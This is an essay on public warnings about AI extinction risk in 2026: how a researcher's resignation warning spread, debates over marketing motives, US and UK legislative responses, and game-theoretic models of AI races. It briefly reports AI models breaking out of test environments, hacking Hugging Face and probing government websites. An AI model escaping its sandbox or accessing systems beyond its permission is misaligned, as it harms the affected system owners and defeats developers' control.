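Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon reached more than 100 million people overnight. That is probably an overstatement, because views count displays of a post and one person can account for several. But his warning also spread well beyond X. He gave television interviews, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

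Some journalists thought Coxon had given the public little specific information. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), Taylor Lorenz accuses him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg points out that he revealed no non-public information about either company. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He was warning about where the industry was heading, so he may have had no scandal to reveal.

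Forlini also complains that Coxon did not say what anyone should do. He did mention a temporary ban on improving what models can do, but he appealed mainly to other researchers. One of Forlini's friends, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Coxon's posts contained no answer. Witte's model predicts that people in this position will try to manage their fear instead of the danger.

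### Why this warning spread

More senior people had said much the same thing before, so Coxon's argument alone can't explain the response. Lichtenberg points to the support Coxon received from serving staff. A departing employee may be bitter or badly informed, but colleagues who intend to keep their jobs have less reason to exaggerate the dangers of their employer's product. Axios reported that the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it. He did so within hours, so nobody can tell how far it would have spread without him.

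The July statement had the support of more than a thousand serving staff, including a chief executive, but caused far less of a stir. It also avoided the word "extinction". Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it is about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products". Gizmodo reported that Sharma warned of a world in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, and named a decade. His bluntness may have mattered as much as his colleagues' support, which would favour Soares's advice to speak plainly.

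Lichtenberg's next explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. Three organisations that track opinion found that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. There was no such anger when Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks. Someone furious about her electricity bill has a reason to share a post attacking AI companies, even if she has never thought about extinction. This helps to explain why Coxon got more attention than Hinton or Leike. It explains less well why she got more than Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning, though his vaguer message may account for that.

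The summer's incidents may also have made people more receptive to warnings. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Days before Coxon resigned, state lawmakers called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Forlini thinks the Hugging Face hack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue.

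But most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the hack in August. If they were at all typical, the hack can't have done much to prepare the general public directly. Journalists and people who follow AI did know about it, and they decided whether Coxon's resignation was news. Coxon also brought up the hack on CNN, so many viewers may have learned of it from him.

Finally, the warning may have spread because it was already being widely repeated. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they come across it and then repeat it to others, so the claim can gain believers without new evidence.

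In a related process called an information cascade, people copy each other because copying seems reasonable. Suppose Anna finds Coxon credible and shares his post, and Ben independently does the same. Carla has doubts, but she thinks two people are more likely to be right than she is, so she shares it too. Everyone after her sees three endorsements, although only two people were convinced, and has even more reason to set their own doubts aside.

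A cascade can start by accident, for example when a few well-connected accounts share a post early. Coxon had barely used his account, but officers of several AI policy groups reposted him within 15 minutes, according to The Daily Wire. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

The views don't measure how many people he persuaded either. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast hardly changed between February and late September. Coxon may have made existing worries more prominent without creating many new ones. There is only one such episode to study, so nobody can say how much each explanation contributed. Of these explanations, a campaigner could try to reproduce only bluntness and confirmation by insiders.

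### The suspicion that fear is marketing

Coxon expected some readers to doubt his motives, and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The suspicion is understandable, because a technology that could kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to make its owners rich. Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before its June document appeared. When Hubinger posted, the company was weeks from a sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

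Critics disagree about what AI companies hope to gain from public fear of AI. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, argues that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted regulation to eliminate its competitors. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues instead that talk of distant dangers helps AI companies escape regulation, and compares them with tobacco companies. It notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

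In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender says such warnings are unsubstantiated claims of power that draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. These accusations are compatible, because a company could want strict rules for its rivals' future models and weak ones for its own present conduct. But if critics treat both supporting and resisting regulation as proof of the same strategy, nothing a company does could be evidence against their accusation.

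Coxon's finances make it unlikely that his warning was marketing. He told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and that he left after four (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He still has equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if fear raised the value of AI companies in general, but calling OpenAI reckless would be unlikely to raise the value of its shares. Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right or that his former employer's motives were equally pure.

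The Daily Wire says there is "no question" that the episode was a planned operation. Its main evidence is that the first reposts came quickly and that the groups behind them, or their affiliates, had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. On Fox News, Coxon denied coordinating his resignation with any third party. Even if campaigners had known about it in advance, that would show only that they had planned publicity, as they do for open letters, and not that Anthropic had arranged for an employee to call it irresponsible. The Daily Wire also says that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously whatever the motive.

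Frightening people also hurts the companies. In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observed that such talk helps companies raise money but puts off customers. By August, Amodei was answering critics who blamed his warnings about jobs and concentrated power for the public backlash against AI (Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026)). After Coxon's posts, a White House adviser demanded that Anthropic postpone its share sale until someone had investigated the claims (The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). A marketing motive is still possible, since a company may care more about investors than customers, but the strategy looks much riskier than critics suggest.

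Some of the people who give similar warnings, including Hinton, have no AI product to sell. Axios' reporters write in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that they had talked to dozens of company insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened. The insiders see models before the public does, but outsiders can't check what the insiders have seen, and Axios calls the warnings impossible to validate.

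A warning can be both profitable and true, so exposing a motive doesn't refute it. Motives matter mainly to listeners who have no other evidence, and incidents provide some. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with its own tests, so people can believe the break-in happened without trusting OpenAI. How much it reveals about extinction risk is a separate question, and The Daily Wire fairly points out that hacking a website is a long way from killing everyone.

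Listeners who accept that the companies are sincere tend to ask why the companies keep developing AI. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport takes Hubinger's words literally and finds Anthropic's conduct intolerable. Marks answers that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they fear that less responsible rivals would take their place. Favaro and Clark likewise say that a pause by one company would achieve little.

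That may be true, but any company in a race can say it without giving anything up. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. On 28 August, about a month after endorsing "Pacing the Frontier", it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

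## Does public alarm change what governments do?

Public alarm about AI has so far changed what politicians say much more than it has changed the law. In the three months after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, senators from both parties called for action and AI became an election issue, but Congress passed none of the main bills on catastrophic risk. The nuclear fears of the early 1980s also produced little legislation, although the president came to share them.

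### How an opinion becomes a law

Public alarm usually has to pass through five stages before it changes anyone's conduct. People must be concerned, and they must rank the issue highly enough that politicians expect to win or lose votes over it. Leaders must then make time for it, legislators must pass a bill, and officials must enforce the law. In the summer of 2026 AI was stuck at the second stage, since far more American voters expected it to cause extinction than ranked it among their top issues.

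An issue can clear the first three stages and still fail. After a gunman murdered 20 children at a school in Sandy Hook, Connecticut, in 2012, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured background checks on all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate the following April because it won 54 votes and needed 60. Opponents were a small minority, but they were organised and many voted on that issue alone.

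Voters also rarely follow the drafting of a bill, while the companies it would regulate follow it closely. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York state legislator Alex Bores complains that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits.

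A president can sometimes skip several stages of policymaking and act alone, so a warning may achieve more by persuading one powerful person than by persuading millions of people. Admirers of *The Day After* believe the film influenced policy this way, by persuading President Reagan.

### *The Day After* and the nuclear freeze

*The Day After* shows a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the slow deaths of survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million Americans.

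By then the campaign for a nuclear freeze had probably passed its peak. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and that year voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983. The Senate rejected a freeze in October, three weeks before the broadcast. The film therefore can't have caused the movement's growth or its one success in Congress.

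Polls usually put support for a nuclear freeze at 70% or more. Yet in 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Most voters evidently favored a freeze but didn't choose a president on that basis.

Researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast of *The Day After* to see whether the film changed their minds. In *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, Feldman and Sigelman (1985) surveyed residents of Lexington, Kentucky, and found that the film made nuclear war more salient but did much less to change views on arms policy. *Before and After The Day After* (Adams and colleagues, 1986) used a national survey and found little of the shift in opinion that the film's supporters had hoped for and its critics had feared.

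The film may have had an effect that these studies missed. Newspapers had argued about it for weeks, so some opinions may have changed before the first interviews. People who did not watch it still saw the coverage, which makes them a poor comparison group. Support for a freeze was also already so high that it had little room to rise.

Reagan had watched the film at Camp David on 10 October. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed". He couldn't say whether it would help the "anti nukes", he wrote, but his own reaction was that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Having a deterrent was already his policy, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast, as planned.

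Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. According to a popular story, the administration then sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting his work, but Meyer has called the telegram a myth.

Reagan had other reasons to fear nuclear war. He had said in April 1982 that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders, and Reagan's own officials briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. The treaty also depended on Gorbachev, who did not take power until 1985. The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, and the film may have strengthened a fear he already had. But the diary can't show that he would have acted differently without the film. Some historians, including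 Lawrence Wittner, give more credit to the peace movement, whose pressure made arms talks politically useful.

AI campaigners would find it hard to repeat the effect of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film that showed a nuclear attack on Kansas. Viewers who remembered the pictures of Hiroshima already knew what a nuclear bomb could do, while a film about AI would first have to convince its audience that the disaster is possible. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons, so two leaders could agree to destroy them, whereas the most advanced AI systems belong to private companies whose investors expect a return.

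### The first reactions in Washington

President Trump rejected the September warnings almost at once. On 13 September he said they were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were behind them (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he called them a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he put fear of AI in the same category as climate change and his own impeachments. That gives his supporters a partisan reason to disbelieve the danger.

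The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also dismissed the warnings. According to The Next Web, he told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harm. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and was moving its classified work to other companies' models, so he was not a neutral judge of warnings from Anthropic's staff.

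Some Republicans disagreed with the president. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's posts, though the remark didn't commit him to any action. It was striking because Cruz chairs the Senate committee that handles much technology legislation and had backed an attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

### What became of the bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would:

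- ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules;
- punish people who break the ban or the pause with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with dissolution, the "corporate death penalty";
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Some existing models can deceive people, so depending on how officials read that clause, the bill might ban much more than superintelligence.

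In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reports. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, published the results on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Most or all of the interviews must therefore have come before his warning spread, so the alarm can't explain this support. The 68% is much higher than the 30% who chose a halt in Quinnipiac's September poll, which offered slowing down as an alternative.

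Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported on the day of the bill's release that it had little chance in a Republican Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Trump and Xi Jinping to make an enforceable deal on AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

More measured bills did not become law either. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July with support from both parties. It would require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)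 reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 16 September, a bipartisan group led by Lori Trahan and Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to speed up a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch", but the Senate blocked the attempt (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). At the end of the same month, a Republican objection stopped Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, from advancing an AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators can pass a bill quickly only if nobody objects. A bill that draws an objection can still pass through the ordinary procedure, in which the majority leader decides what gets a vote.

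The timing was also bad. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Two weeks later, bipartisan talks on a Senate bill had stalled. A warning eight weeks before an election may benefit from candidates looking for something to talk about, but legislators are about to leave Washington.

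The House passed a bill to shield households from the energy costs of data centres, but Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. This fits the view that voters move politicians most easily on harms they can see, such as higher electricity bills.

In October, Anthropic proposed its own draft bill, under which registered outside evaluators would assess advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and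 colleagues, 2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The imminence requirement would be hard to meet for loss of control, which might give no warning before it was too late.

### Promises, subpoenas and state laws

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House preferred such self-policing to regulation. Public alarm probably helped produce the accord, though OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had broken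 into or probed government websites. Auditors with no legal powers can still embarrass a company, but breaking the accord carries no penalty comparable to those in the Sanders bill.

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the end of January 2027. Emil Michael, who had dismissed the warnings in September, is one of the force's vice chairs. Federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

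The Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Unlike the accord, a subpoena is legally binding. The investigation's purpose is less clear, because an administration that resents Anthropic's warnings could use it to protect consumers or to punish a critic.

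States went further than Congress. On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Coxon's resignation the day before is unlikely to have produced these laws, because the legislature's session had ended in August. The alarm more plausibly led to Newsom's executive order of 18 September, which speeds up the implementation of a law on independent oversight of AI companies. The order changes only the timetable, but the last stage, enforcement, often depends on timing.

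The clearest changes in policy concerned data centres. Lichtenberg reports that over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. A town council can refuse a building permit without the consent of the Senate or the president, so opponents need far fewer approvals to stop a data centre than to pass a federal law.

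### The antitrust suit

Speaking publicly about slowing AI development led to a lawsuit against AI companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said he would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access to its systems. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments.

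Within a week, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had sued the four companies. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, and they want to represent other customers too. The law lets a company decide on its own to slow its work, but generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer customers.

It is hard to say whether public statements can amount to an agreement. Four executives who fear the same danger may reach the same conclusion independently, and stating it publicly is not a conspiracy. But when one proposes a slowdown and another accepts on the same day, a suspicious customer can call it a deal. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

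The suit did not stop OpenAI from pausing the training of its most capable models on 25 September, or from announcing three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. But even if the subscribers lose, lawyers will have a reason to advise executives against inviting rivals to slow down. Anthropic's warnings about AI may have harmed the company in other ways. In its share sale documents, it told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, though its quarrel with the Pentagon could explain this equally well.

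### Britain

In Britain, campaigners had been lobbying legislators since well before the September alarm. ControlAI, a London campaign group, briefs parliamentarians on superintelligence and asks them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 members of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had endorsed its call.

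ControlAI's approach avoids the problem of low salience, because a legislator can sign a statement whether or not her constituents care about the issue. But she gives up little by signing, and most of the signatories don't control what Parliament debates. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill.

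After Coxon's resignation, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Neither could make their proposal government policy. A British government with a majority can usually pass the bills it wants, so the decisive step there is getting ministers to put a bill on the agenda. In the United States, that step is not enough, because a minority of senators or the president can stop a bill even if it has wide support.

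### The November elections

The congressional elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. This figure is not directly comparable with the 6% who had put AI among their top two issues in June, because the NBC question combined two subjects and did not limit voters to two priorities. The 56% would include people who voted over their electricity bills as well as people who voted over extinction. A CBS exit poll found that substantial majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, and that this opposition favoured Democratic candidates.

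In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that voters appear to have given Congress a mandate on AI, but that it is unclear what Democrats will do with it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

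Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to pass most bills over determined opposition, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats can investigate without Republican votes or Trump's signature, and on election night Senator Ed Markey promised a large number of subpoenas.

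## Can calling AI a race make rushed development more likely?

In theory, calling AI a race can make a government rush if it convinces that government that a rival will not slow down, or that losing would be unbearable. Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one side must win. American politicians often use it to argue against safety rules. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

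### A story that can do harm by itself

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of talking as if there were one. It argues that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Suppose an official is considering a rule that would delay each new model by six months for testing. She would see the delay as six months of lost profits if she thinks of AI as an industry, but as a six-month advantage for China if she thinks of it as a race. In the second case, she may reject the rule even if no one in China is racing.

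*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that people who believe in a race start to treat ethical considerations as "impediments" to remove. A 2019 essay in *Foreign Affairs* argues that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country will fall behind.

In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the story of a US-China race for global dominance a fiction, because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He thinks there is a real race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, but that it is mostly between American companies. He also fears that the fiction could come true. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum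 and Dung share this fear in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They think China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted.

China's published plans give some support to this view. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the country's main AI strategy is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. The article is not independent evidence, since its author wrote the paper behind it with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The evidence is also better at showing that China has not declared a race than that it isn't running one, because the article reports that the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build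 AGI, and a government could keep a secret programme out of its published plans.

### How beliefs about a rival decide the outcome

International relations scholars have long studied the security dilemma, in which a state that fears its rival takes a step to protect itself, the rival sees the step as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. The United States might build data centres because it is afraid of falling behind. Chinese officials can't be sure what the Americans will use them for, so they build their own, and American officials take this as proof that they were right to worry. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how far the other has got.

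Arbel and Tokson argue that race framing can create a security dilemma where there was none. That may overstate the effect of framing, because Chinese officials would notice hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres whatever American politicians said, though what politicians say does help those officials guess what the data centres are for.

Whether two rivals can avoid racing depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI systems, gives an example about autonomous weapons. If two countries both limit these weapons, they stay roughly equal, which is good for both. But if only one builds them, it gains a decisive edge and the other suffers its worst outcome. Each country therefore does better by building, whatever the other does,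 and they end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but each will wait for it only if he trusts the other not to chase a hare. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. The stag hunt payoffs below are theirs. Replacing one of them, the payoff for racing alone, with an invented number turns the situation into a prisoner's dilemma.

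| What the two countries do | Your payoff in the stag hunt | Your payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| You race and the rival holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| You hold back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does (12 against 10 if the rival holds back, 1 against 0 if it races). In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on how likely you think the rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is greater than 1/9, about 11%. A leader who sees a 30% chance that the rival will hold back should hold back. If speeches about a race convince him that the chance is only 5%, he should race, even though the rival's behavior hasn't changed.

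Restraint looks easy with these payoffs because being left behind is only slightly worse than both sides racing. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, a leader would need to be 58% confident that the rival would hold back before doing the same. Race framing can therefore encourage rushing by raising the perceived stakes as well as by reducing trust. Vice President Vance has said that if America pauses, it could find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Someone who believes that will need much more reassurance that China would also hold back before supporting a pause.

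In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, even though it thinks China probably would not, because 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of China going ahead at 5%, it would stop. The decision depends on the government's estimate of Chinese intentions, and the argument about race framing concerns that estimate.

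### How much safety a race costs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to work out how much safety developers would give up to win. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of building AI that works as intended. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster instead.

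The model also includes enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much each team would mind another team's success. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Real people have held very different positions on this scale. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses an enmity above 1, a level Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials who think this way might accept a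 double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know exactly how capable the other is. The leader can afford some precautions, but if it takes too many, the other team can overtake it by taking fewer. The leader will choose the highest level of safety at which the other team has no reason to do this:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

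With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To catch up, the other team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader has a 50% chance of success, which is worth 0.6 to the other team, or 0.3 on average, so the other team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.7, the other team could have overtaken it with a safety level just under 0.5. Overtaking would have been worth about 0.5 to the other team, compared with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for staying behind, so it would have lowered its safety and overtaken the leader.

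| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

Speeches can change enmity, though not how good a country's engineers are. If they make each side dread the other's victory so much that enmity rises from 0.4 to 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 has to cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but only the trailing team's matters here, because the leader is trying to remove that team's reason to overtake. If the United States is ahead, an American speech that frightens Beijing reduces the precautions that American developers can take without giving Chinese developers a reason to overtake them.

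Speeches can also change how large people think the lead is. A leader who is 0.2 ahead but has heard that the rival is only 0.1 behind will choose a safety level of 0.25 when it could have chosen 0.5 and still won. Anyone who exaggerates a rival's progress to get money or lighter regulation makes this mistake more likely.

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If both capabilities are known, the average lead is a third, so the leader's safety also averages a third and the chance of disaster is 67%. If neither team knows either capability, a team that cuts its safety slightly can't tell whether the cut will win it the race, but the cut will certainly make its AI more dangerous if it wins. The possible gain and the added danger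 balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is about 35% if the capabilities are known and zero if they are not.

According to Transformer, two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, say officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race. In the model, an accurate answer can make a disaster more likely, which puts people who advise governments in an uncomfortable position. The scholars reply that AI itself is winning, which doesn't reveal how far ahead either side is.

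The result doesn't mean that all secrecy is good. Two countries that agreed to hold back would each need to know whether the other was keeping its promise, though not which of them had the better engineers. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust, which they hope would reduce enmity.

Adding competitors usually makes things worse. If five teams know nothing about each other's capability and enmity is 1, each chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. This matters if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is between companies. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson thinks American companies race without regulation largely because the United States is competing with China. He thinks only an agreement between the two countries would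 make it possible to control the companies.

The teams in the model can't stop or agree to slow down together, so it can't show whether a treaty would work. They choose their level of safety once, although real developers could change course after an accident. Every unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, whereas some real precautions barely slow development and some research makes AI both safer and more useful. The teams also know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real developers disagree widely about that, and one who thinks the danger is imaginary may skip precautions even without a rival. The exact percentages therefore don't apply outside the model. Its main lesson, that fear of a rival's victory makes a developer less careful, depends much less on these details.

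### The case for race framing

Many people who describe AI as a race have thought about all this and still believe they are right, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who takes the danger of catastrophe seriously.

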